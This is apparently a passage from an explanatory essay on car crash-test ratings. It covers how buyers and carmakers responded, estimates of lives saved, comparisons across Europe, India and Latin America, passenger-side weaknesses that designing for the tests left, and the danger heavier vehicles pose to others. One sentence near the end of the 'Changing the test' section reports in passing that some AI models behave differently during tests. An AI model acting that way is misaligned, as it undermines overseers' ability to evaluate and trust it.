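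The survey only narrows v, the share of buyers who can see a safety measure, to between 14 and 78 percent, a range too wide to be very useful. A buyer may forget the number of stars, or follow a magazine that used the ratings to decide which cars to recommend.

The best evidence on demand comes from sales data. In *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) used monthly US sales by model from 2013 to 2017 to estimate how buyers trade off crash ratings against other features. They then simulated what would happen if buyers saw an exact safety score instead of a few broad grades. In the simulation, enough buyers switched to safer cars to cut deaths by 7.4 percent, or about 1,850 a year. The estimates imply that at least some buyers care about crash ratings, since buyers who ignored them would not have switched. But the 7.4 percent is what finer ratings might add, not what the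 existing ones have achieved, and it assumes that people would use a decimal score as readily as a broad grade.

### What carmakers do about them

Carmakers design for the tests. In 2004 the average new car that NHTSA tested earned 4.6 stars for the driver in the frontal crash and 4.4 in the side crash. More than 95 percent of that year's frontal and side tests produced four or five stars. By the 2012 model year, about 90 percent of rated vehicles earned a "good" rating on the IIHS side test, which began in 2003. IIHS stopped testing roofs in 2022 because almost every vehicle was getting the top rating.

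WardsAuto reports that after the Windstar campaign, engineers at DaimlerChrysler tried to improve the side-crash score of a minivan that was almost ready for sale. Changing the structure would have cost millions of dollars and delayed the van by at least six months, so they made smaller adjustments that raised the expected rating for rear passengers from three stars to four. They aimed for five in the 2003 model. Competition over ratings led the company to make the van safer, but the rush to get it to market kept the improvement small. Delay mattered less once the company could plan ahead.

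The width of the bands also affects what engineers do. Liu and colleagues explain that a firm just below a threshold has a strong reason to cross it, but a firm already above it has no reason to improve further, since buyers will not see the difference. By 2005 most cars were in the top two bands, and GAO concluded that NCAP gave manufacturers little incentive to improve and gave buyers little basis for comparing cars. A tester has to keep making the tests harder so that manufacturers still have a reason to improve.

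Rising scores do not prove that ratings caused the redesign, because legal requirements were tightening at the same time. The speed of the legally required frontal test rose to 35 mph, the speed NCAP used, over a three-year phase-in that began with cars built in September 2007. New federal side-impact rules effectively required side airbags. In some cases the ratings seem to have come first, which made it easier for regulators to require what many cars already had. Proposing a rule could also get carmakers to act before it took effect.

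According to FenderBender's *Study* (2019), the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, found that carmakers were improving crashworthiness about three times as fast as in the mid-1990s. The institute's Matt Moore credited the growing use of safety ratings in marketing. Rear cameras, which the government had made compulsory, and automatic front braking, which carmakers had promised to fit to all their cars, were spreading even faster. All these improvements take decades to reach most cars on the road because people keep their old ones.

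This ranking supports mandates, but governments and carmakers tend to choose features for universal adoption that are already cheap and proven, and such features would have spread quickly anyway. A rear camera is also far easier to add than a stronger body.

The same overlap makes it hard to judge NHTSA's own favourite example. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) credits the agency's checkmarks for recommended technologies with helping them spread. In 2011, when NHTSA began to recommend forward collision warning, about 6 percent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria. By 2023, 92 percent did. The share with automatic braking before a crash rose from under 5 percent to over 80 percent in about six years. No federal rule yet required automatic braking, so the law cannot explain that rise, but the carmakers' promise to install it and falling sensor prices can explain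 some of it.

### Whether better-rated cars save lives

Some of the people responsible for the ratings campaigns doubted that the stars meant much for safety on the road. Helen Petrauskas, who was head of safety engineering at Ford while it was advertising the Windstar's five stars, told WardsAuto that when she last looked there wasn't "a lot of correlation" between the ratings and real-world performance. An NHTSA official said he did not know what separated four stars from five, but that the gap between one and five was big.

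Studies of fatal crashes mostly find that better ratings are associated with fewer deaths, though the size of the difference varies widely. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) summarise three earlier IIHS studies that compare cars rated good with cars rated poor. Drivers of good-rated cars were 70 percent less likely to die in side crashes. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were only 12 percent less likely to die.

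In the third study, Farmer (2005) examined collisions between a car rated good and one of the same type rated poor. In head-on collisions, the driver of the good car had 74 percent lower odds of dying, with an uncertainty range of 28 to 91 percent. Across all collisions between such pairs, the odds were 34 percent lower, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect.

In records that include ordinary crashes, the proportion of people hurt differs less between well-rated and badly rated cars than one might expect, though the relative reduction can still be significant. As a hypothetical example, if a better car cut the chance of severe injury from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, the risk would be a quarter lower, but at least 98 people in 100 would escape severe injury in either car. A rating can therefore be useful even if it predicts little about the outcome of any one crash.

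A more serious objection is that careful people may choose well-rated cars, a doubt that also applies to Volvo's record in Sweden. Schumacher and colleagues did find that people in lower-rated cars were less likely to be wearing seat belts.

Farmer's approach deals with part of this problem by comparing two cars in the same collision. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the problem remains because, for example, the faster or more aggressive driver may hit something else after the first impact. Their own analysis of two-car crashes still finds signs that safer drivers choose safer cars.

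Their solution uses the thresholds between grades. Two cars with almost the same test measurements, but on either side of a threshold, should protect people about equally well. If death rates drop sharply at the threshold, the likely reason is that more cautious buyers have picked the car with the better grade. Liu and colleagues estimate that drop and remove it, which leaves the part of the death rate that varies smoothly with the crash measurements. The method works only if cautious buyers choose by the published grade. Those who choose by brand or read the detailed results could still distort the answer.

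### How many lives

Schumacher and colleagues estimate that improvements made in response to the IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Their calculation starts with E, the proportion by which the death rate per registered vehicle is lower in good cars than in the rest. If a share G of cars is good, total deaths are proportional to 1 − E·G. Had the share stayed at its starting level, G₀, deaths would have been higher, and the difference is

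lives saved = F · E · (G − G₀) / (1 − E · G)

where F is the number of deaths that occurred. With 1,000 deaths, E = 0.19 and a rise in the share of good cars from 20 to 80 percent, the formula gives about 134 lives. The value of E is the one they found for belted people in the original frontal test, and the other numbers are invented.

The original frontal test accounts for 24,920 of the lives saved, the side test for 18,224, and roof strength for only 1,432. More than two-thirds of the people saved under the original frontal test were not wearing belts, and E for them was 0.44. That is a surprisingly large effect for a better structure to have on unbelted people, and some of it may come from differences between the drivers or the ages of the cars.

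The estimate is probably too high, mainly because it assumes that the share of good cars would never have risen without the IIHS tests. Carmakers were also responding to NCAP, to the law and to better engineering software, and would surely have made some of the same changes anyway. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for this by limiting the comparison to cars with airbags and stability control once federal rules on them existed, but that lowered the total by only about 4 percent. They did not adjust for drivers' age and sex or for vehicle weight. Two omissions may push the estimate down, since they did not count the tests' role in encouraging side airbags before the law did, and they left out cars that IIHS never rated.

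Federal standards and seat belts have saved many more people than ratings have. In a 2024 NHTSA report cited by Schumacher and colleagues, Kahane and Simons estimate that half a century of vehicle improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone. They attribute about half of those to seat belts, and most of the total to federal standards. They also attribute some to the first few years of NCAP, but give no number for either rating programme after that, because they could not separate its effect from improvements they had already counted.

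The IIHS estimate averages about 1,860 lives saved a year and stays below 6,000 in every year. Even 6,000 would be about 15 percent of the 2019 total, and the estimate already makes a generous assumption about what carmakers would otherwise have done. The comparison is rough, because the two studies count differently and the IIHS figure leaves out any lives saved by NCAP, but it suggests that ratings have saved far fewer lives than seat belts and legal standards.

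These totals exclude the effects of safer roads and less drunk driving. Traffic deaths per 100 million miles travelled fell 15 percent, from 1.75 in 1993 to 1.48 in 2003, as star ratings and IIHS ratings were introduced. The Department of Transportation attributed the decline to more belt use, fewer alcohol-related deaths and its vehicle programmes, but did not say how much each contributed. The ratings can't be credited with the whole decline, and there is no good way to determine their share.

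US crash-test ratings seem to have caused part of the gain in car safety. They gave carmakers a reason to compete on protection beyond the legal minimum, and probably brought some improvements forward by several years. But every car still had to meet the legal minimum, and the competition needed testers whom the carmakers did not control.

### The programmes in 2025 and 2026

NCAP has changed slowly. Its last major upgrade was for 2011 models, when NHTSA added more injury measures, a smaller dummy and a side crash into a pole. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add a pedestrian-protection test and four driver-assistance technologies for 2026 models. The carmakers' trade group asked for a delay of at least a year, partly because the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedure. In September 2025 NHTSA agreed to wait until the 2027 models.

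The trade group also complained that a pass-fail rating would give companies no reason to improve gradually. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in broad grades. NHTSA accepted that comparative ratings would be useful but did not want to wait for them. The first pedestrian results came out in September 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from ten manufacturers passed. A manufacturer can decline to submit a result, and the car's page then notes this.

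In August 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop two older tests, one for side airbags and one that checks whether a vehicle tips when it swerves sharply. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* reports that the agency believes both had achieved their purpose. The same proposal would delay updated crash-protection ratings by two years, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). IIHS has already replaced its original frontal and side tests with updated versions. It also plans to publish evaluations of heavy commercial trucks, according to Motor1's *Heavy-Duty Trucks Are Finally Getting The Safety Ratings They Need*.

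The legal minimum is also changing slowly. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and that the agency had finished six by 2022, all late. NHTSA's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. Once a mandate takes effect, it may spread a safety feature faster than a rating does, but it can take a long time to arrive.

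The current example is automatic emergency braking, which a 2024 rule requires on all new cars from September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. Most new cars pass NCAP's existing braking test, but the rule is much stricter. It requires systems that intervene at up to 90 mph when another vehicle is ahead and detect pedestrians in the dark.

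## The same carmakers with and without ratings: Europe, India and Latin America

Every company that sold cars in the United States faced the same federal standards and published ratings, so it is hard to tell how much effect either had. Many of those companies also sold cars in countries that had neither. A firm's engineering knowledge is roughly the same across its markets, so comparing the cars it built for each one is the closest thing to an experiment on what leads carmakers to compete on safety.

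Until 1998, European law required only one crash test. A car with no dummies inside hit a solid wall at about 30 mph, and it passed or failed depending on how far the steering wheel moved. Nobody published the results. The AA, a British motoring club that helped to found Europe's rating scheme, wrote in *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) that buyers had no idea whether one car was safer than another. European carmakers had competed for decades under those conditions.

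### The fight over Europe's crash tests

By 1994, government laboratories had designed a better frontal test, the 40 percent overlap crash that IIHS was also using by 1995. The car hits a barrier faced with crushable honeycomb, which stands in for the front of another car.

The European carmakers' association lobbied against the new tests, according to Ward's *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*. In December 1994 the European Commission proposed to postpone them for more research, and to use an angled-barrier test that most existing models would have passed easily. It also weakened the side test, in which a moving barrier hits the car. The laboratories wanted the barrier 300 mm above the ground, so that it would miss the stiff door sill. The Commission chose 260 mm and admitted it had no experimental results to support that height. Consumer and motoring groups campaigned for the original tests,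 and the European Parliament voted unanimously to restore them in June 1996.

Ward ran Global NCAP, which promotes crash testing worldwide, so this is one side's account. If his account is right, carmakers resisted even a rule that would have bound them all equally, perhaps because each would still have had to pay for the redesign.

The law applied to new designs from October 1998 and to existing ones only from October 2003. A British minister told parliament that this timetable would let manufacturers make the changes while developing new models (Hansard, 1998).

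Britain's transport department had meanwhile started its own crash tests. It had spent £1,035,000 by November 1996, and industry representatives had asked it to present the results fairly and objectively (Hansard, *New Car Assessment Programme*, 1996). Only a small part of the spending went on cars. The department bought two each of seven small models at an average of £8,500, or about £119,000 in all (Hansard, 1997).

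In November 1996 the Swedish road authority, the international motoring federation (FIA) and a consumer testing group joined the department in the new European programme, Euro NCAP. It used the laboratories' frontal test but ran it at 64 km/h instead of the 56 km/h in the upcoming law, which gives the crash about 31 percent more energy. Manufacturers may pay for tests of their own cars, which could compromise the programme's independence. Hobbs and McDonough explain in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)* that the testers usually buy the cars from ordinary dealers, as NHTSA does, and do so anonymously.

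### One star, four stars, five stars

In February 1997, Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven cars that were all legal to sell. The maximum was then four stars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports three stars for the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo, two for the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio, and one for the Rover 100.

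In the frontal test, the driver's door of the Rover split apart and the cabin became unstable. The windscreen pillar moved back 488 mm and the steering wheel 312 mm. The testers needed tools to open the door. Even so, Euro NCAP (1997) judged that a little improvement would have earned the car a second star.

Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass and that no car could get four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 got four, the only one of 13 family cars to do so. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *The European New Car Assessment Programme*, take this as a sign of how quickly manufacturers can respond, but five months is too short to develop a car, so Volvo must have done most of the work before the first ratings were published. The S40 showed that existing engineering could earn four stars and that the other companies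 had not been using it.

The crash test's role in ending the Rover 100 is also less clear than the usual story suggests. The AA says the car went off sale less than six months after the test, as a direct result. Yet Honest John's *Rover 100 ends* (1997) dates the last one built to 23 December, more than ten months after the test. The car was already old, since it was essentially the Metro that Rover had launched in 1990. Rover could legally have sold it unchanged until 2003, so the law did not hasten its end, though bad publicity may well have.

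The Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars from Euro NCAP in June 2001. Euro NCAP had made a fifth star possible by adding a test in which the side of the car hits a pole, which rewarded airbags that protect the head. Ward reports that 79 percent of cars sold in the European Union had five stars by about 2018.

The new law took effect during the same years, so Euro NCAP was not responsible for all of the improvement. The AA says the programme has helped save more than 78,000 lives, but Ward gives almost the same figure for the ratings and the law together. The European Commission, which was one of Euro NCAP's sponsors, called it the most important mechanism for making cars safer.

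Equipment that the law did not require is better evidence of the ratings' effect. Euro NCAP began to reward seat-belt reminders in 2002, and within two years they were becoming common. In a study that van Ratingen and colleagues cite, observers in European cities compared belt use in similar cars with and without reminders. They found that when the reminder had a light and a loud sound, about 80 percent of the drivers who would otherwise have gone unbelted wore a belt.

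### Stars and injuries on the road

Higher scores would mean little if they did not protect people in real crashes. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports of collisions between two cars from 1994 to 2000. Because both drivers were in the same crash, differences in speed, weather and road largely cancel out. The relative risk for a group of rated cars is

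R = (both drivers hurt + only the rated car's driver hurt) / (both drivers hurt + only the other driver hurt)

where "hurt" means severely injured or killed. A figure below 1 means that drivers of the rated cars did better than the people they collided with.

| Stars | Both hurt | Only rated car's driver | Only other driver | R | R adjusted for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 80 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
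| 3 | 68 | 59 | 140 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Three-star cars look best before the adjustment because they were the heaviest. After the adjustment, the risk of severe or fatal injury fell by about 12 percent with each additional star, but minor injuries showed no such pattern. The four-star row is based on only 59 crashes. Lie and Tingvall warn against using the stars to predict any one model's safety record, since companies that take safety seriously may do well both in tests and on the road without one causing the other.

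Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues had far more data in a later Swedish study, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*. They found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death 40 percent lower. A similar study in 2010 had put the two reductions at 23 and 68 percent, according to *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, a review by Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer for Germany's federal road institute. The estimate for serious or fatal injury barely changed between the two studies, while the estimate for deaths, which are rarer, changed a lot.

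In German crashes, drivers of better-rated cars also tended to be less badly hurt. Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* examined severe head-on crashes between two rated cars. In 220 of them, the cars had different ratings and one driver was hurt worse than the other. The driver of the better-rated car was less badly hurt in 140 of those 220. After allowing for weight and the drivers' sex, Pastor estimated that someone in a four-star car had about a 70 percent chance of being less badly hurt than someone in a one-star car.

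Most of this evidence concerns drivers in collisions between cars. Within those limits, star ratings measure how well a car protects its occupants, so a car with zero stars is dangerous to ride in.

### Five best-selling cars in India

In January 2014, seventeen years after the Rover 100's test, Global NCAP published India's first independent crash tests. It tested the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800 (the country's best-selling car), the Tata Nano, the Ford Figo, the Hyundai i10 and the Volkswagen Polo. Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India's Cars Are Unsafe* reports that all five scored zero stars for adult protection in a 64 km/h frontal crash. Together they made up about a fifth of new cars sold in India the year before.

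Three of the five cars had European equivalents with good ratings. According to Carbuyer's *VW Polo and Ford Fiesta fail India crash tests*, the European Polo and Fiesta had five stars and the older i10 had four.

Those scores exaggerate the gap somewhat. Global NCAP tested the entry-level version of each car, without airbags, whereas Euro NCAP tests the best-selling version. Since 2009 a European rating has also covered much more than a frontal crash. A fairer comparison is the United Nations' basic frontal test, which the UN had adopted from European law. Karthik H (2014) reports in *Figo, Alto 800, Nano, i10, Polo receive Zero-star in global NCAP tests* that four of the five cars failed that test too. Europe had required every new car to meet that standard since 2003.

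Some of the cars had weak bodies as well as no airbags. The Figo's body stayed stable in the crash, but the Maruti Swift's showed signs of collapsing in a later test. Global NCAP's *UN Crash Test Standards Would Make Cars Safer In India* concludes that airbags would have improved protection in the Swift but not in the Datsun Go. Buyers cannot see a weak body the way they can check an equipment list for airbags.

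Volkswagen responded by withdrawing the Polo variant, according to Autocar's *Indian cars are unsafe, says Global NCAP*. Lok Sabha's *Safety Standards for Small Cars* (2014) records that three weeks after the results, members of the Indian parliament asked whether the country's crash tests were much weaker than international ones. By 2018 India was applying the UN frontal test, and in 2023 the government started its own star ratings, Bharat NCAP. The embarrassing 2014 results probably helped bring about the crash-test law, though other countries were adopting the same test at the time.

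### Latin America: ratings without much law

Latin NCAP had started earlier, in October 2010, with nine small or popular models. ANCAP, the Australian rating programme, lists one star for seven of them, including cars from Ford, Volkswagen, Fiat, Chevrolet and Peugeot. It lists four stars for the Toyota Corolla and zero for the Geely CK. Latin NCAP blamed the low ratings partly on the lack of airbags in the basic versions it tested. With the manufacturers' help, it also crash-tested the same models with and without an airbag, and found that the airbag clearly helped.

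Again, the cars had problems beyond missing airbags. ANCAP (2012) reported that several had major structural differences from the same model built for another market. It said that Latin American governments did not regulate vehicle standards and that manufacturers were taking advantage of this. Two years after the first results, almost 40 percent of the cars tested had scored one star or less.

The first car to earn five stars in Latin America was the Spanish-built SEAT Leon, in 2013. Models from Suzuki, Chevrolet, Renault and Nissan got zero stars in the same round (ANCAP, 2013). Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, found that cars with zero or one star still dominated the region's best-seller lists, even though buyers could look up the scores. It named seven manufacturers whose low-scoring models would have been illegal in the United States or Europe.

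Brazil had adopted the UN frontal test by 2018, and Mexico was due to follow in 2019, but large differences between markets remained. Jalopnik's *Latin NCAP Is Tired Of Zero-Star Safety Ratings* describes zero-star results for a Renault Duster and a Suzuki Swift, each with two airbags, while safer versions were on sale in Europe. In June 2022 Global NCAP presented the results of a crash between a Hyundai Grand i10 sold in Mexico and its American counterpart. The Mexican car did much worse (Andrade, 2022, *NCAP Warns of Double Standards Regarding Safety*). Differences between rating schemes cannot explain this result, because the two cars were in the same crash.

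### Income, law and visible safety

Buyers in India and Latin America had less money than buyers in western Europe, which might explain much of the difference in airbags. A company may leave out an airbag because its customers prefer a lower price, and a family that cannot afford a safer car may stay on a motorcycle, which is even more dangerous. Lower incomes are a poor explanation for weak body structures, because buyers cannot choose to save money on structural strength if they don't know they are giving it up.

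Income also cannot explain fast changes within one market. Europeans were not much richer in 2001 than in 1997, and Indian incomes had not jumped when Volkswagen withdrew its Polo. Indian law had not changed by then either, so publicity is the likely cause. However, the Indian example covers only one company and one model.

The European Union provides a better test, because its poorer members had the same crash standards as the richer ones. At first Euro NCAP rated the best-selling version of a car, and manufacturers sold less well-equipped versions in smaller markets, often in central and eastern Europe. From 2007 it required the equipment behind a rating to be standard, with few exceptions, and by 2012 it allowed no exceptions. Van Ratingen and colleagues, who helped to run the programme, say that this spread head airbags and stability control across the continent without a law requiring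 them. The equipment was probably getting cheaper anyway, but the poorer countries got it while their incomes were still lower.

Ratings probably do less where buyers have little money to spare. That fits Latin America, where many bad cars remained among the best-sellers after their scores were published. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, ratings raise v, the share of buyers who can see the difference, but not w, the amount those buyers would pay. In the earlier invented example, the firm adopted the measure once v reached 0.8, with w at 10. If w falls to 4 and v stays at 0.8, the measure brings in only 3.7 against a cost of 4, and the firm skips it. A legal minimum works no matter how little buyers can pay.

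Carmakers competed in all these markets. The five Indian cars came from five companies, and European firms had been competing long before 1997. Nobody has measured whether competition was equally intense everywhere, but it clearly did not produce safe cars by itself. Volvo had built a car good enough for four stars before the ratings began, but most of its rivals had not. Companies that fitted head airbags to earn stars in Europe sold cars without any airbags in markets where no one was checking their safety.

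## What crash ratings miss: untested crashes, heavier vehicles and pedestrians

A crash test stages one kind of crash and measures injuries only to the dummies in the car. Manufacturers that compete on the results have less reason to improve protection in other crashes or for other people. Some carmakers, for example, strengthened only the side of the car that testers crashed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people can gain by aiming at it. Buyers can also protect themselves with a heavier vehicle, which puts other people in more danger without lowering the vehicle's rating.

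### The passenger's side

The small overlap test that IIHS introduced in 2012 sends a car at 40 mph into a barrier that covers a quarter of its front, on the driver's side. It imitates a car's front corner hitting a tree, a pole or another car. The barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes, and most models did badly at first. Manufacturers responded by strengthening the occupant compartment and, in some cases, extending the bumper. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

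IIHS had tested only the driver's side because a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. "Intrusion" in the table means how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| Model | Passenger-side result | What happened, compared with the driver's side |
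|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same intrusion, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
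| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the driver and passenger sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used a different material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side alone, so even an expert could not have found the weakness by looking. Some difference between the sides is natural, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell.

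Drivers were better protected, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, so none of this was cheating. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. The share of buyers who could see a stronger passenger-side corner, v in the rule for a profit-seeking firm, was practically zero, so a manufacturer that paid for one could expect no extra sales from it.

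The older moderate overlap test, in which the barrier covers 40 percent of the front, had not caused the same gap, although IIHS ran it on the driver's side too. When IIHS ran this test on the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS explained that manufacturers sell many of the same models worldwide, and testers in right-hand-drive countries crash what Americans would call the passenger's side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the RAV4 had been the worst of the seven in the small overlap crash, so its good result supports the explanation.

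### Changing the test

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required an acceptable or good result for its highest 2018 award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) describes the first round, in which ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None had a marginal or poor rating for structure. The most common fault was now in the airbags. In the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the front airbag and hit the dashboard.

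The 2016 group were small SUVs and the 2017 group were midsize cars of later model years, so this was not a before-and-after comparison. Still, IIHS had said in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and many of the midsize cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for its test and for one the government was considering. Subaru evidently knew how to protect passengers in this crash before it did so in all its models, since its Outback was among the best performers while its Forester kept the old marginal rating through the 2018 model year.

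A car could also earn a good rating with a weaker passenger's side. The Mazda 6's structure moved inward by up to 9 inches there, compared with 5 on the driver's side, but the car still earned a good rating because its belts and airbags worked well.

More recently, the weak spot has been the back seat. The redesigned 2025 Nissan Kicks got a poor rating in IIHS's updated moderate overlap test, which puts more weight on protecting rear passengers. Nissan then changed the rear belts, and IIHS (2026) rates Kicks built after June 2026 as good.

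IIHS has limited the harm from carmakers designing for its tests by changing the tests. It could do so because real crashes, like those that led to the small overlap test, showed what the existing tests had missed. This method is slow, and people have to get hurt before it works. It also requires many accidents whose causes investigators can identify, and a tester that can act on their findings. Cars are also easier to test in one respect, because their structure is the same in the laboratory as on the road, whereas some AI models behave differently during tests.

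### Why the heavier vehicle does better

Even a perfect test of one car against a wall would not show how it fares against a heavier vehicle. Suppose two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ meet head-on, each travelling at speed u, and lock together. Momentum is mass times velocity, and a collision does not change the total. Afterwards both vehicles move at

V = u · (m₂ − m₁) / (m₁ + m₂)

in the direction that the second one was going. If the second is heavier, it pushes the first backwards. The first vehicle's speed has therefore changed by

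u + V = 2u · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

and the second's by 2u · m₁ / (m₁ + m₂). Both changes happen in the same fraction of a second, so the people in the lighter vehicle experience more force. At 35 mph the formulas give:

| Vehicles | Change in speed, first vehicle | Change in speed, second vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 lb and 3,000 lb | 35 mph | 35 mph |
| 3,000 lb and 5,000 lb | 44 mph | 26 mph |
| 5,000 lb and 5,000 lb | 35 mph | 35 mph |

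A driver who switches to the heavier vehicle gains 9 mph of protection, and the other driver loses as much. If both switch, each has the same protection as before. Buyers rather than manufacturers are competing here, but manufacturers profit by selling them heavier vehicles.

A vehicle's size protects the people inside differently from its weight. *Vehicle size and weight*, a guide by IIHS statistician Monfort, explains that a longer front end has more room to crumple before the crash reaches them. This protection doesn't depend on pushing another vehicle backwards. Large vehicles usually have both advantages, so buyers have reason to associate size with safety.

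IIHS showed the effect of hitting a larger vehicle in 2019 by crashing a small Kia into a midsize Kia SUV, and a Toyota minicar into a large Toyota. Both smaller cars did badly, despite good ratings in all five IIHS tests relevant to drivers.

### How much harm the extra weight does

White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for each million "light trucks" (the American category that includes pickups and SUVs) that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are killed each year. For every fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others.

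Crandall and Graham had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1989, arguing that fuel-economy standards had cost lives by leading manufacturers to build lighter cars. In a working paper that preceded her article, White (2002) replied that studies using nationwide or state totals could not separate the effect of weight from that of seat belts, airbags and other changes over the same years. She used records of individual crashes instead.

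Her working paper also shows how both sides could be partly right. Imagine a town with ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $10 if both vehicles are heavy, $15 if both are light and $25 if they differ. If p is the share of heavy vehicles and crashes pair vehicles at random, the expected total is

150 + 200p − 250p²

The cost is $150 when every vehicle is light. It rises to $190 when 40 percent are heavy, then falls to $100 when all of them are. A fleet of only heavy vehicles is the safest in this example, but the town has to go through a more dangerous mix to reach it. Real traffic can never consist only of heavy vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are in effect very light vehicles.

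Anderson and Auffhammer's *Pounds That Kill* (2014) found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50 percent, with the weight of the victim's own vehicle held constant. They used data on 4.8 million collisions in eight US states, according to *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their working paper. The chance of a death in one of those collisions was 0.19 percent, and a 47 percent increase, the working paper's main figure, would raise it to about 0.28 percent. Anderson and Auffhammer estimated the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents per gallon of petrol.

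White argues in a working paper that no existing law or institution makes drivers of heavy vehicles take account of this harm. If so, the penalties that a lighter design would avoid, L in the rule, are close to zero. The amount buyers would pay for that design, w, may even be negative, because many of them want the weight.

These estimates come from older vehicles, and newer SUVs are much less dangerous to people in cars. The stiff front structures of SUVs used to sit too high, so they rode over the hood of a smaller car instead of hitting the part built to crumple. From 2009, under a voluntary commitment, carmakers lined up these structures with those in cars. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports that people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than with another car in 2011–16, but only 20 percent more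 likely in 2017–22. Pickups were still almost twice as deadly as cars.

IIHS helped broker the commitment, so it has an interest in calling it a success, but the fall for SUVs is large. Competition for buyers doesn't explain the change well, because SUV buyers gained little from it. The agreement meant that no carmaker had to bear the cost alone. IIHS may have cared more than buyers did because the insurers that fund it pay claims for people in both vehicles.

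The same study found that, beyond a point, extra weight now does little to protect a vehicle's driver and endangers people in other cars. The average vehicle in the study weighed 4,000 pounds. For cars below that weight, another 500 pounds meant 17 fewer driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year, and at most one more death in the cars they hit. For pickups above it, another 500 pounds meant at most one fewer driver death and seven more deaths in the cars they hit.

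### Should ratings count weight?

American frontal crash ratings do not reward a vehicle for extra weight, so they are a poor guide to a buyer's own risk in a crash with a larger vehicle. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) examines what would happen if the ratings counted weight.

They started with the effect of an IIHS award, Top Safety Pick, on sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019. IIHS often changes the requirements, so the same test results can earn the award in one year and miss it in another. By comparing such cases, Duong and Scott could separate the effect of the award from the effect of a better car, and they found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent. They then used collisions between two cars to compare the protection that goes with an award with the protection that comes from weight. Their imaginary rating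 is

adjusted award = award + (γ/δ) · (w − w̄)

Here w is the vehicle's weight in thousands of pounds (not the buyer's willingness to pay, as in the earlier rule) and w̄ is the average weight. The risk of death falls by γ for each extra 1,000 pounds and by δ for an award. Their estimates put γ/δ at about 1.9, so 1,000 pounds would count for nearly two awards. Multiplying 1.9 by the 11 percent implies that another 1,000 pounds would raise a model's sales by about 20 percent, on top of whatever buyers already pay for size.

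Buying heavier vehicles would raise the average vehicle weight, which would make weight more valuable to the next buyer. In a second version of the model, each 100-pound rise in the average leads buyers to choose vehicles 7 pounds heavier. Duong and Scott estimate the cost in other people's lives at about $213 million a year, or between $174 million and $363 million depending on how quickly vehicles are replaced.

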